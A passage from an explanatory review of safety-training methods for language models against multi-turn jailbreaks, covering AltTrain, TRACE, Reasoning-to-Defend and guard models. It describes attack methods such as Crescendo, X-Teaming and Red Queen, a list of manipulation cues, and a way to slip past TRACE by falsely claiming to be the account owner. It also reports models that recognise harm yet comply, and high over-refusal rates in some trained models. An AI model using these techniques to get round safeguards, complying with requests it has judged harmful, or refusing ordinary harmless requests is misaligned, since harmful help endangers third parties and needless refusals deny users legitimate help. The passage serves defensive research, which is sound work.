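Researchers without OpenAI's resources have tried simpler methods, mostly using SFT alone. In *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) turned an existing refusal dataset into reasoning data for their method, Safety Chain-of-Thought. Each training response starts with a summary of the user's intent, followed by a yes-or-no judgment, with a reason, on whether the request falls into any of eight harm categories, such as harassment or privacy violations. If the judgment is yes, the response ends with a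 refusal.

The training data started with 4,994 short harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini rewrote these in slang and dialect, or wrapped them in role-play and persuasive arguments, so that the model being trained had to recognize the harmful request despite the disguise. Harmless examples used the same format and ended with the model's original answer, which discouraged it from refusing everything.

Yang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 26 types of attack and reported attack success rates near zero. They compared their method with safety prompts, circuit breakers and a model trained against automated attacks. But they didn't train a model to refuse the same rewritten requests without the reasoning, so the rewriting may account for some of the improvement. The comparison between Intent-FT and refusal training has the same problem.

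### Judging the reasoning step by step

A model can also judge its own reasoning as it goes along. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-to-Defend*, had a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, write traces for ordinary and harmful instructions. Each step of a trace ends with a label that marks it as safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking. DeepSeek-R1 supplied the first labels, and a guard model then made them more precise. A smaller model learns to reproduce the labelled traces through SFT. An extra term in the training objective makes it better at choosing the labels:

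L = −log σ(log P(t⁺) − log P(t⁻))

Here t⁺ is the correct label, t⁻ is its opposite, P is the probability the model gives each one, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the model favours the correct label more strongly. On six models, PAIR's attack success rate was between 38% and 66% without a defence and at most 11% with Reasoning-to-Defend. The defence most like refusal training was SFT on a mixture of safety examples and ordinary instructions. It did about as well as Reasoning-to-Defend on four of the models, but on Mistral-7B, PAIR succeeded 46% of the time against it and 11% against Reasoning-to-Defend. These attacks each used a single prompt, but labels on the model's own text might help against gradual escalation, since Crescendo builds on what the model has already written.

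STAIR (safety alignment with introspective reasoning), a 2025 method, uses search to find which reasoning steps lead to good answers. Its developers first fine-tune a model to reason in separate steps. The model then tries many continuations of a step, and a tree search scores each one by the answers it leads to. The score combines safety and helpfulness, so a more helpful answer scores higher if it is safe and lower if it is unsafe. The developers then train the model to prefer the better steps. They can also use the search data to train a separate scorer that picks among candidate continuations while the model answers users, though this takes extra computing.

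### Models that recognise harm and comply anyway

Long reasoning doesn't make a model safe by itself. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem may lie in what the model learned to reason about. The study covered seven open reasoning models, five of them smaller models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, and two from the S1 family.

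The researchers first checked whether the models could recognise harmful requests, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests from XSTest. They started each model's reasoning trace with a sentence that ended in "I think this query is" and compared the probabilities of "harmful" and "benign" as the next word. Reasoning models and ordinary chat models both ranked the harmful requests above the harmless ones almost perfectly. But when the models answered the harmful requests freely, the reasoning models complied far more often than the chat models.

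According to the paper, reasoning models learn from solutions to maths and coding problems that restate the problem and then solve it. These solutions have no step for deciding whether the problem should be solved, so a model trained on them can recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it.

The researchers borrowed the idea of Intention Analysis and prompted the models to consider whether a request was harmful before answering, but harmful answers remained common. In one case, a user asked an S1 model for a sexist email about a colleague. The model wrote that this would be unethical and illegal, then added that it would write the email anyway because the user had requested it.

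### AltTrain

AltTrain, the remedy that In and colleagues propose, inserts a judgement between understanding and solving. A trace has three parts:

- Problem understanding is a single sentence that restates the request, taken from the start of a trace written by R1.
- Harmfulness assessment is one sentence that begins "I think this instruction is harmful because" or "I think this instruction is not harmful because". GPT-4o writes it for the training data.
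- Conditional reasoning depends on the assessment. For a harmful request, the trace ends with a fixed sentence to the effect that it needs no further consideration. For a harmless one, the rest of R1's original reasoning follows, and then the answer.

The training set has only 1,000 examples, about 900 harmful and 100 harmless, picked at random from an existing dataset called SafeChain. The harmful examples contain no final answer, so the model practises stopping without writing a refusal to the user. Supervised fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model took about an hour on one graphics card.

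The table below shows averages, in per cent, across the five sizes of R1 model. The harmful replies column averages results from two sets of plain harmful requests and four sets of jailbreak prompts. Over-refusal is the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused. The last column is average accuracy on three maths tests and one coding test.

| Training | Harmful replies | Over-refusal | Maths and coding |
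|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4 | 0.6 | 63.4 |
| SafeChain, 40,000 examples | 68.4 | 0.4 | 61.1 |
| STAR-1 | 19.9 | 27.0 | 64.3 |
| DirectRefusal | 8.6 | 30.2 | 58.6 |
| AltTrain | 6.7 | 29.4 | 63.6 |

SafeChain trains on R1's reasoning after a guard model has filtered out unsafe examples, so the trained model keeps R1's habit of solving whatever the user asks. STAR-1, an open method modelled on deliberative alignment, uses 1,000 carefully chosen examples. DirectRefusal replaces the reasoning in each harmful example with a short statement that the model should not answer, so it is refusal training in the format of a reasoning model.

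On single messages, the written judgement made models little safer than DirectRefusal did. On the 7-billion-parameter model, DirectRefusal was clearly safer, with 6.8% harmful replies to AltTrain's 14.3%. But AltTrain damaged the model less, cutting its coding score from 77.4% to 70.1%, while DirectRefusal cut it to 31.1%.

A better test of the judgement itself is to remove only that sentence from the training data. This raised harmful replies from 14.3% to 31.5% on the 7-billion-parameter model and from 4.8% to 15.6% on the 8-billion-parameter model, so the sentence does matter in this kind of trace. Removing the restatement of the problem made both models safer, with under 2% harmful replies. R1 often begins by adopting the user's task, as in "Okay, so I need to figure out how to", which probably makes the model more inclined to finish it. The researchers kept the restatement to protect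 reasoning ability, but this helped reasoning in only one of the two models.

The method is also sensitive to the mix of training examples. With no harmless examples, both models refused about 84% of harmless XSTest prompts. With 500 harmless examples, over-refusal nearly disappeared, but about 73% of replies to harmful prompts were harmful, almost as many as with no training. With a larger dataset of 3,000 examples, over-refusal on both models dropped to 2.4% and the rate of harmful replies hardly changed. Intent-FT, tested on different models, stayed robust with five harmless prompts for every harmful one.

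Because its traces are short, AltTrain used an average of 69 tokens per query, while STAR-1 used two to four times as many and SafeChain six to ten times as many. AltTrain's average presumably comes mostly from requests that the model refuses, since it still reasons at length about harmless maths problems.

### The Crescendo test

In and colleagues also ran Crescendomation on the R1 models with 7, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o played the attacker and had up to eight turns. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4.1-mini judged that any reply fulfilled the harmful task. The rate of harmful responses was 52.5% without safety training, 32.5% with SafeChain, 22.5% with STAR-1 and 15% with AltTrain.

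Those percentages come from ten tasks on four models, or 40 conversations per method. The attacker succeeded in 21 conversations against the untrained models, 13 against SafeChain, nine against STAR-1 and six against AltTrain. The improvement over no training is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between nine and six could easily be. Each conversation ran only once, whereas Russinovich and colleagues ran each task ten times.

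The tasks range in seriousness from a recipe for methamphetamine and a white nationalist manifesto to a profane rant about inflation and a story in which one man cuts another with a knife. The last two were AltTrain's only failures on the largest model. No model produced the drug recipe or a requested sex scene, even without safety training, so those two tasks didn't help compare the methods.

The Crescendo test didn't include DirectRefusal, which came close to AltTrain on single messages. The experiment therefore can't show that a written judgement protects against gradual escalation better than refusal training does.

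### Why single-message training might carry over

AltTrain's training prompts were all single messages, but the training may still help in conversations, partly because it teaches the model to judge requests before answering more than it teaches new facts about harm. The models could already recognise harmful requests, and a thousand randomly chosen examples were enough to make them act on it. Since the model writes a trace before every reply, it should make this judgement at every turn, with the earlier messages in its context. If its ability to recognise harm extends to conversations, it can use that ability in the judgement.

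The judgement may also interrupt the momentum that Crescendo relies on, as the model's own reminder did in Russinovich and colleagues' profanity test. AltTrain makes the model write something similar before each answer.

The paper gives one example of this working, in which an attacker wanted an article in the voice of someone who self-harms and denies that it does damage. The attacker first asked why people self-harm, then how such a person might justify it to themselves and play down the consequences. The other models answered and eventually wrote the article, while the AltTrain model refused the second question and kept refusing. The researchers take this as evidence that the AltTrain model detects intent as it emerges over the conversation.

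It could also be a sign of general caution. A relative or a counsellor might ask that second question, and a model that refuses alarming messages would refuse it without considering what came before. The paper's own numbers make this hard to dismiss. The table sets the over-refusal rate of each model on XSTest beside the number of Crescendo attacks, out of ten, that succeeded against it:

| Model size (billion parameters) | STAR-1 over-refusal | STAR-1 successful attacks | AltTrain over-refusal | AltTrain successful attacks |
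|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30.0% | 0 | 31.6% | 1 |
| 8 | 21.2% | 0 | 14.0% | 2 |
| 14 | 10.4% | 4 | 20.8% | 1 |
| 32 | 9.6% | 5 | 11.2% | 2 |

Crescendo attacks succeeded in two of 40 conversations with the four models that refused more than 20% of harmless prompts, and in 13 of 40 with the four that refused 14% or fewer. With ten conversations per model, this is only a rough pattern, and AltTrain held up better than STAR-1 among the less cautious models. But it means the Crescendo result for the 1,000-example version may not apply to the 3,000-example version, which rarely refuses harmless prompts and which the researchers didn't test over several turns.

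Another useful test would be to put the same suspicious question in a harmless conversation, such as one with a worried parent, and check that the model answers it. None of AltTrain's 1,000 training prompts comes with an earlier message that could change the verdict, so the model never had to learn that the same question can be harmless in one conversation and harmful in another.

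## Training the model to analyse the whole conversation at every turn

To teach a model to judge a message by what came before it, a developer needs training examples made from whole conversations. The developer also has to decide what the model should write after each user message, including the innocent-looking ones that begin an attack. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure for this in *TRACE*, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write a structured analysis of the conversation so far before every answer. They then repeated the training on Qwen3-8B.

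*SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) describes an earlier method, STREAM, which trains a separate moderator model on conversations that people annotated with safety reasoning. The moderator warns the main model about hidden malicious intent. In TRACE, a stronger language model writes the annotations, and the model that answers the user also does the analysis.

### What the model writes

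At turn t, the model receives a system prompt p and the conversation so far, τ_t. It writes an analysis s_t and then an answer a_t, and the user sees only the answer. Training shapes the probability π(s_t, a_t | p, τ_t). The analysis has four parts, which the model writes in this order:

- c_t is a set of manipulation cues, each tied to the turns where it appears.
- h_t contains a benign and an adversarial reading of the user's intent, each with an explanation and a plausibility score from 1 to 10.
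- j_t is a risk score from 1 to 5.
- α_t is an action, ALLOW, CAUTION or DECLINE, with a written justification.

Miah and colleagues define 11 cues, which they took from research on persuasion and from known jailbreaks:

- Social pressure: rapport-building (flattery or familiarity that prepares for a later request), emotional-pressure (urgency or guilt), authority-claim (a professional role used as a reason to drop safeguards) and academic-pretext (research or education used as a permission slip).
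- Structure: gradual-escalation (questions that narrow towards something harmful), task-splitting (a harmful task cut into harmless-looking parts) and semantic-proxy (approaching the target through something related to it).
- Reframing: hypothetical-framing (fiction or role-play) and normalization (the argument that the material is routine or easy to find).
- Evasion: refusal-exploitation (using the model's earlier refusals or concessions as leverage) and obfuscation (ciphers, euphemisms or hidden instructions).

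A sensitive topic doesn't count as a cue. Mentioning a research project should count as the academic-pretext cue only if the project makes a worrying request look acceptable.

The risk score determines the action:

| Risk score | Conversation so far | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | ALLOW |
| 2 | Sensitive topic, but believably harmless | ALLOW |
| 3 | Heading towards harm, though a normal answer to the latest message would be harmless | CAUTION |
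| 4 | Disguised request whose normal answer would be harmful | DECLINE |
| 5 | Openly harmful | DECLINE |

Under ALLOW, the model answers in full and adds no warnings. Under CAUTION, it stays helpful but keeps to general information and leaves out details that would advance a harmful plan. Under DECLINE, it refuses and offers a related alternative if a useful one exists.

The model chooses between 2 and 3 by considering whether the messages together reveal a harmful direction that no single message would. It chooses between 3 and 4 by considering whether a natural, helpful answer to the latest message would contain harmful material. TRACE therefore judges both the user's goal and the next answer. If the user who wanted to know when "that person" is away from home then asked about running shoes, the second test would give a 3, and the model would answer. The rubric is a little ambiguous here,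 because its definition of 5 also covers conversations that leave no doubt about harmful intent, whatever the latest message is.

TRACE keeps the whole rubric in the system prompt during training and use, whereas deliberative alignment removes the safety policy from the prompt so that the model has to learn it. At each turn, the model sees its earlier answers but not its earlier analyses, so it analyses the conversation afresh. When Crescendomation deletes a refused message, neither the refusal nor the analysis behind it remains in the conversation, so the model has no evidence for the refusal-exploitation cue.

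### The stranger and the runner

The analysis has to distinguish the running-route conversation from a harmless version in which the user is the runner. She asks how fitness apps share running routes and what a public route reveals. Then she asks whether a stranger who knew only her first name and town could find her account, and finally whether that stranger could tell when she is away from home.

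These invented traces apply TRACE's rubric to the fourth message of each conversation:

| Part | User asks about someone else | User asks about herself |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | gradual-escalation, turns 1 to 4: the questions narrow from how an app works to one person's absences | None |
| Benign reading | 3. A neighbour or old teammate might ask one of these questions, but would rarely need all four about the same person. | 9. She is checking what her own account gives away, and each question follows from the one before. |
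| Adversarial reading | 7. Together the answers would identify a runner, her account and the hours when her home is empty. | 2. Someone could pretend to be the runner, but nothing in the conversation suggests it. |
| Risk score | 4. A helpful answer would explain how to work out a private person's absences. | 2. The topic is sensitive, but the request is believably harmless. |
| Action | DECLINE | ALLOW |
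| Answer | Declines, and suggests contacting the person through the app | Explains that regular run times reveal a routine, and how to hide start points, limit who sees a run and post later |

The first two messages are the same in both conversations, so the traces for those turns should also be the same, with no cues, a score of 1 and ALLOW. Any other trace would require the model to know what comes later. Careful people could disagree about the score for the third message. An old teammate would look for an account using a first name and a town, which suggests a 2, but after a question about what routes reveal, the request could also be the point where the conversation's direction becomes apparent, which suggests a 3.

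The twin also shows how an attacker could get round the analysis. A stalker can write "my account" instead of "her account" and get the ALLOW answer. The model can't check whose account it is, and the cue list has no entry for falsely claiming to be the person concerned. The damage is limited in this case because only the account's owner can change its settings. But the ALLOW answer also includes the point that regular run times reveal a routine, which helps a stalker as well as the owner.

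### The training conversations

Miah and colleagues collected 4,000 adversarial conversations by running five automated attacks, including Crescendo and ActorAttack, on 300 harmful goals from HarmBench and JailbreakBench. They used Qwen3-32B as the attacker against Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B, and GPT-4o as the attacker against GPT-OSS-120B. They reserved 120 of the goals for the final tests. For balance, they added 2,400 ordinary conversations on non-sensitive topics from public collections.

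The last 600 conversations are sensitive but harmless. Each began as a single prompt from OR-Bench, a set of prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake. A language model first confirmed that an assistant should answer the prompt. The researchers then generated up to three earlier exchanges that escalate towards it. A model trained on these conversations can't treat every escalation as an attack, because some end in a harmless question.

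A conversation with T user messages gives T training examples, each containing the conversation up to one of those messages. The training set had 4,900 conversations and 18,200 examples, of which 12,500 were used for SFT and 5,700 for RL. The 4,900 conversations are fewer than the 7,000 collected, probably in part because some goals were kept back for testing.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the analysis for every example. For ordinary conversations, the training answer is the original reply. For sensitive ones, Claude wrote the answer too. For adversarial ones, Miah and colleagues replaced the attacked model's reply with a safe refusal wherever the label was DECLINE, and otherwise kept the reply.

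The rubric calls for a limited answer at CAUTION, but the SFT example pairs the CAUTION analysis with whatever the attacked model wrote, and that model was not given the rubric. Some of those replies probably go into more detail than the rubric allows, and the RL stage has to correct this.

Replacing only the answer to be learned probably leaves the attacked model's earlier replies in the examples from later in an attack, including any replies that had begun to help. This is useful because it trains the model to refuse after it has apparently been cooperating, much as Qi and colleagues trained models on replies that begin harmfully and turn into refusals.

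Most of the harmless data is easy to tell apart from the attacks. Two language models wrote the attackers' messages, while many of the ordinary conversations came from real people and covered non-sensitive subjects. A model could get most of the labels right by recognising the subject or the attackers' style, without working out anyone's intent. Only the 600 harmless conversations on sensitive subjects make this harder, and they aren't matched to particular attacks.

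Other teams have built twins that resemble the attack more closely. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) starts from an attack conversation. One language model finds the turns that support the harmful outcome, another rewrites them to serve a safe goal, and an evaluator checks that the result is harmless. The twin stays close to the attack in topic, wording, length and progression, so a model can't infer the label from any of these. The runner's questions about her own account are this kind of twin.

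### Who checks the labels

The model learns to imitate Claude's judgement, so it also learns Claude's mistakes. Miah and colleagues checked 200 examples (125 adversarial and 75 benign), about 1% of the training set. Two trained graduate students labelled each one independently, using the same rubric as Claude.

The table shows the agreement between two annotators on three parts of the analysis. For cues, agreement is the number that both annotators marked divided by the number that at least one marked. For the other two parts, it is weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In both measures, 1 is perfect agreement.

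| Annotators | Cues | Risk score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First student and second student | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| First student and Claude | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Second student and Claude | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

On the cues, Claude agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with each other, but it agreed less well on the action, which matters most to the user. Miah and colleagues attribute this to the step that converts scores into actions. If one annotator gives a 3 and the other a 4, the scores are close, but the first leads to CAUTION and the second to DECLINE.

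The high agreement figures come partly from easy cases, since everyone will give an ordinary conversation a 1. There are no separate figures for conversations near the boundary between 3 and 4, or for sensitive but harmless ones. The check also can't show that the rubric's boundaries are in the right places, because the students applied the same rubric.

### Does the labeller know how the conversation ends?

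*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a long line of research in which people who knew an outcome overestimated how likely it had looked beforehand, and a study of clinical timelines in which language models shifted in a similar way. A labeller who had read the fourth message about the stranger would probably find the third suspicious, and perhaps the second, and the model would learn to judge them the same way.

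TRACE avoids most of this problem because Claude labels each example separately, seeing only the conversation up to that message and not the attacker's target. An early message in an attack should therefore get the same label as it would from a harmless user. The trained model seems to have learned to treat such messages this way. Miah and colleagues print the first two turns of a Crescendo attack aimed at breaking into someone else's server. The second message asked how to set up a remote connection to a server. The model found no cues, scored the benign reading 9 and the adversarial reading 2, and explained the standard steps in full.

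The drawback is that the model helps in the early stages of an attack. *Agent MechSuits* (2026), which covers AI agents that run commands on a computer, describes the same dilemma. Labelling every step of a malicious task as harmful would make a detector less useful for deciding when to step in, but labelling the preparatory steps as harmless may understate their risk. The detector's developers labelled only the steps that carry out an attack as harmful, and separately tested labels that took later harmful steps into account.

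Some detectors deliberately use labels based on how the conversation ends. *SafeDream* (2026) describes a detector that predicts whether a dialogue will eventually reach a harmful reply, and scores it on how early it raises the alarm. These labels suit a system that only raises warnings, but a model that used them to refuse would turn away people who had so far asked nothing wrong.

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, measured how much the choice of label matters. They trained a guard model, TurnGate, that reads the conversation and the main model's draft reply, then passes or blocks the reply. For each attack they marked the first turn at which the conversation, including the draft, would give a capable person enough information to reach the harmful goal. Their labelling system knows the attacker's goal, but it doesn't have to estimate how suspicious the user looked.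 It only has to judge whether the information is sufficient. They used 8,000 attacks and 8,000 harmless conversations with similar technical vocabulary, and tested the versions below on goals kept out of training. The figures are percentages:

| Training | Harmless conversations left alone | Attacks blocked too early | Attacks blocked at the right turn | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, one label per conversation | 60.9 | 62.9 | 28.2 | 8.9 |
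| SFT, one label per turn | 93.0 | 9.8 | 16.3 | 73.8 |
| SFT, one label per turn, weighted | 84.0 | 27.8 | 34.3 | 37.9 |
| The same, followed by RL | 83.4 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 17.7 |

When trained with one label for a whole conversation, the guard learned to block too readily and interrupted about four in ten harmless conversations. With a label for each turn, it let nearly all of them through but missed almost three-quarters of the attacks, probably because most turns in the training data are labeled "pass". Giving more weight to turns where errors are more serious helped a lot. RL then halved the remaining misses, but a larger share of the blocks came too early. These results come from a small guard model that never talks to the user, so they don't transfer directly to TRACE. But they suggest that labels for each turn, which TRACE also uses, aren't enough without a training signal that penalizes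 some errors more than others.

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the question of early turns by labelling what the model did instead of what the user wanted. The researchers train a guard for AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend or partner. They find the first harmful reply in a conversation, use everything up to and including that reply as the unsafe example and everything before it as the safe one, and discard the rest. This teaches the guard exactly where the harm begins, but not how to notice a user who is working towards a harmful reply.

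### The supervised stage

In the SFT stage, the model learns to reproduce the analysis and the answer together. The loss is

L = −E[log π(s_t, a_t | p, τ_t)]

where E is the average over the training examples. The loss falls as the model gives higher probability to each token of the labelled text. Miah and colleagues ran five passes over the 12,500 examples, training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. They describe these examples as coming from the adversarial and the ordinary conversations, and mention the sensitive but harmless ones only for the RL stage.

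SFT teaches the format well but is an imprecise way to teach the decision, because the action takes up only a few of the several hundred tokens in an analysis. If the model copies the explanations almost perfectly but writes CAUTION where the label is DECLINE, the loss barely changes, even though the user gets a different answer.

### The three rewards

In the RL stage, the model writes eight attempts for each example and a scoring system compares them. Each attempt gets three rewards. If its analysis is malformed, for example because a field is missing or the risk score is outside 1 to 5, all three rewards are −2.

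The risk-score reward has a weight of 0.3 and compares the model's score with the label. An exact match receives a reward of 1. The penalty is 0.2 for a score one step too high and 0.4 for a score one step too low, because Miah and colleagues consider missing an attack worse than suspecting a harmless user. An error of two or more steps receives a penalty of 1.

The cue reward, with a weight of 0.2, compares the two sets of cues. If the label has at least one cue, the reward is

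(correct − 0.5 × (missed + invented)) / number of labelled cues

and it can't fall below −1. If the label has no cues, an empty set earns 1 and each invented cue costs 0.5, down to −1.

The consistency reward has the largest weight, 0.5. A fifth of it checks that the action the model wrote matches its own risk score. The rest depends on the answer, which another model, Qwen3-8B, classifies in three ways: whether it refuses, partly complies or fully complies, whether it contains useful information, and how harmful it is on a scale from 1 to 3. How these verdicts turn into a reward depends on the labelled action:

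- For ALLOW, a useful and harmless answer earns up to 1, while a refusal and a harmful answer both cost 1.
- For CAUTION, any harmless engagement with the topic earns up to 1, borderline content costs 0.5, and a refusal or a harmful answer costs 1.
- For DECLINE, each of the three verdicts becomes a number between −1 and 1, and the reward is their average. An answer that wraps harmful instructions in fiction and fools the judge about harm still loses points for complying and for being informative.

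Short answers receive a lower reward under ALLOW and CAUTION. Miah and colleagues added this because the model otherwise drifts towards brief, empty replies, which are neither harmful nor outright refusals.

Suppose an example is labelled with a risk score of 4, DECLINE and two cues, and the model gives a 3, writes CAUTION and finds one of the cues. The risk score is one step too low, so its reward is −0.4. The cue reward is (1 − 0.5 × 1) / 2 = 0.25. The judge rates the model's cautious answer partly compliant, informative and harmless, and these verdicts score 0, −1 and 1, which average 0. The action matches the model's own risk score, which adds a 1, so the consistency reward is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The weighted total is 0.3 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.03.

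The same formulas give these totals for other attempts at the example:

| Attempt | Risk score (0.3) | Consistency (0.5) | Cues (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 4, both cues, plain refusal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Score 3, one cue, plain refusal | −0.4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Score 4, both cues, harmful answer | 1 | −0.6 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Score 3, one cue, cautious answer | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
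| Score 3, one cue, harmful answer | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.25 | −0.37 |

In the third row, the model analyses the attack perfectly and writes DECLINE, then gives the harmful answer. It still earns a higher reward than the cautious answer in the fourth row, whose only faults are a score one step too low and a missed cue. Models are known to recognise harm and comply anyway, and these weights could penalise that more heavily. This might never affect the trained model, because SFT may make such attempts rare and a plain refusal earns more than either answer. Miah and colleagues don't report how often the analysis and the answer disagreed.

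The second row is similar. The model writes CAUTION but then refuses, and the consistency reward is still 1 because the judge compares the answer with the labelled action and nothing compares it with the action the model wrote. Training pushes both the analysis and the answer towards the same label, but no reward directly requires the answer to follow from the analysis.

The risk-score reward also gives the same penalty to all one-step errors in the same direction. Giving a 4 instead of a 5 lowers the reward by 0.4 but changes nothing for the user, since both scores mean DECLINE. Giving a 3 instead of a 4 also lowers it by 0.4, but the user gets an answer instead of a refusal. Only the consistency reward can reflect this difference.

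For DECLINE, the rewards also favour bare refusals over the helpful redirection in the rubric, because offering a related alternative might count as partial compliance or useful information, both of which lower the reward. Under the rubric, the model should avoid opening with "I cannot", but in one printed example, where an attacker used a film script to ask about poisoning pets, the trained model's answer begins with those words. In another, it declined to write an advertisement tempting children to eat detergent but offered to discuss advertising ethics, so RL hasn't removed redirection entirely.

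### Combining the rewards

This RL stage scores each attempt relative to the other seven at the same example. The usual method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), adds up an attempt's rewards, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the totals are. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed in *GDPO* that this loses information. If two attempts earn totals of 0 and 1, GRPO turns them into −0.71 and 0.71, and it gives the same values for totals of 0 and 2. GDPO scales each reward separately before adding them, so the second pair gets −1.41 and 1.41, twice the values of the first.

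Miah and colleagues use this method but leave out the division by the standard deviation, to keep the rewards on their original scales. Their formula for attempt i is

A_i = Σ_k w_k (R_k,i − mean(R_k))

where R_k,i is the k-th reward for that attempt, w_k is its weight, and the mean is over the eight attempts. Without the division, it makes no difference whether one subtracts the average before or after adding the rewards, so this equals the attempt's weighted total minus the group's average total. If the eight attempts above averaged 0.5, the cautious answer would get −0.47 and the correct refusal 0.5. As printed, then, the formula is GRPO without the division, which Liu and colleagues also tested. In their experiment on teaching a model to use software tools, it did as well as their own method on correctness but failed to learn the required format. TRACE's −2 penalty for a malformed analysis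 may prevent that particular failure.

Liu and colleagues also found that weights don't reliably set priorities. If one reward is much easier to earn than the others, the model tends to pursue it whatever its weight. They address this by giving the easy reward only when the attempt does well enough on the hard one. In TRACE, that could mean rewarding cues and risk scores only when the answer is acceptable. The perfect analysis followed by a harmful answer would then score lower than the cautious one.

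RL roughly halved the average attack success rate that remained after SFT. Miah and colleagues also trained a variant without the sensitive but harmless conversations, using a judge that scored only harm. It resisted attacks even better but refused far more harmless prompts. Because they made both changes at once, it is unclear which one caused the extra refusals.

### Why score two readings?

Miah and colleagues expect a model that writes one assessment to commit too early. It may lean towards refusing because the topic is sensitive, or towards helping because the wording is polite, and then write reasons to match. They borrowed the remedy from the analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique Richards Heuer developed for intelligence analysts, in which the analyst lists every plausible explanation and checks the evidence against each. Two separate scores also distinguish a conversation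 with strong signs both ways from one with hardly any signs at all. With a single score, they might both come out as "50% suspicious".

Their evidence is that, among cases with an adversarial score of 5 or 6, the action shifted smoothly from DECLINE to ALLOW as the benign score rose from 2 to 8. This happened both under attack and on harmless prompts about sensitive topics. But the same model writes the scores and the action in one pass, so the pattern would also appear if the model determined the action first and then produced scores to match it.

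The printed examples give some reason to doubt that the benign and adversarial scores are independent. The pairs are 9 and 2, 8 and 3, 6 and 5, 4 and 7, and 3 and 7. Each adds up to 10 or 11, as it would if the model were choosing one score and deriving the other from it. Five examples are too few to be sure, and the range of benign scores in the middle cases suggests that one score doesn't exactly determine the other.

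The output format also conflicts with the instructions, which tell the model to make the strongest case for each reading before scoring it. The format puts each score before its explanation, and because a language model generates text in order, the explanation can't influence that score. It can still influence what comes later, including the risk score. Putting the explanations first would have no downside and would be closer to the technique that inspired the design.

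Miah and colleagues did not retrain the model without the second reading or without the cues, so the effect of each part of the analysis is unknown. For AltTrain, by contrast, removing the one-sentence judgement clearly made the models less safe.

### What happens turn by turn

Miah and colleagues also recorded what the trained model wrote at each turn. Under attack, it flagged at least one cue at 4% of first turns and at 85% of seventh turns. Its actions shifted too, from 97% ALLOW at the first turn to 76% DECLINE at the seventh. In harmless conversations, it flagged almost no cues at any turn.

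This is good evidence that the model doesn't refuse attackers from the start. It answers the opening questions and treats the conversation as suspicious later, in line with its training labels. Training on whole-conversation labels, as in the first row of Shen and colleagues' table, would probably have produced many more early refusals.

This is weaker evidence that the model *accumulates* evidence over the conversation. The last messages of an attack are more openly harmful than the first, so a model that read only the latest message would also flag more cues as the attack went on. In X-Teaming, one of the attacks, the plan ends with a direct request for the harmful target. Attackers also rephrase after a refusal, so the model's own refusals help create new cues.

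The set of conversations also changes from turn to turn. Crescendo and X-Teaming conversations end as soon as the attack succeeds, so only those in which the model resisted the attack for six turns reach a seventh. Conversations where it missed the signs have already ended, which raises the 85% figure. ICON, another attack, uses three-turn conversations, so none of them reach the seventh turn.

Miah and colleagues conclude that the cues respond to manipulative framing and not to sensitive topics, because the cues almost never appear in harmless conversations. Supporting that conclusion would require harmless conversations about sensitive topics, but theirs appear to be ordinary. Although they report that the model leaves the cues empty on sensitive but harmless prompts, those prompts are single messages, with no history that could look like escalation.

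A matched pair of conversations would make a stronger test. If the model flags gradual-escalation when the user asks about a stranger's absences, but leaves the cues empty when a runner asks about her own, it must be using more than the topic. To check that it uses the earlier messages, a tester could then keep the fourth message of the stranger conversation and replace the first three with messages about a parcel the user has promised to deliver to a neighbour.

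## Comparing the training with refusal training under gradual escalation

TRACE makes the model write several hundred extra tokens at every turn. This is worthwhile only if it stops attacks that refusal training lets through, or stops the same attacks while refusing fewer harmless requests. The Crescendo test of AltTrain by In and colleagues was too small to distinguish AltTrain from its nearest rival, and did not include refusal training. Miah and colleagues ran a much larger test that included two models given refusal training on attack conversations.

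### What a fair test needs

The test goals have to be new to the model, because a model trained to refuse help with one crime may only have learned to recognise that crime. Miah and colleagues therefore kept 120 goals out of training.

The test attacks also have to be new to the model. In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on SafeMTData, a set of refusals built around the ActorAttack method. ActorAttack's success rate fell from 44.0% to 8.9%, but the paper's own new attack, X-Teaming, still succeeded on 49.1% of goals against the same model, and on 93.7% when the attacker had more attempts.

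*Red Queen* (Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack in which the user claims that a friend or colleague is planning a crime and asks what the plan might look like, supposedly to help stop it. The paper's defence, Red-Queen-Guard, reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%. But when Miah and colleagues tried seven other attacks on Red-Queen-Guard, the average success rate was 37.5%.

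The attackers in the comparison should also adapt to the model's replies. The Red Queen attack is a fixed script that the model receives all at once, so an attacker who meets a refusal can't try a different approach. X-Teaming rewrites a message when the model's last reply was less harmful than the one before. Rahman and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 70.7% without rewriting and 92.7% with a single rewrite against a Llama-3-8B model trained on SafeMTData.

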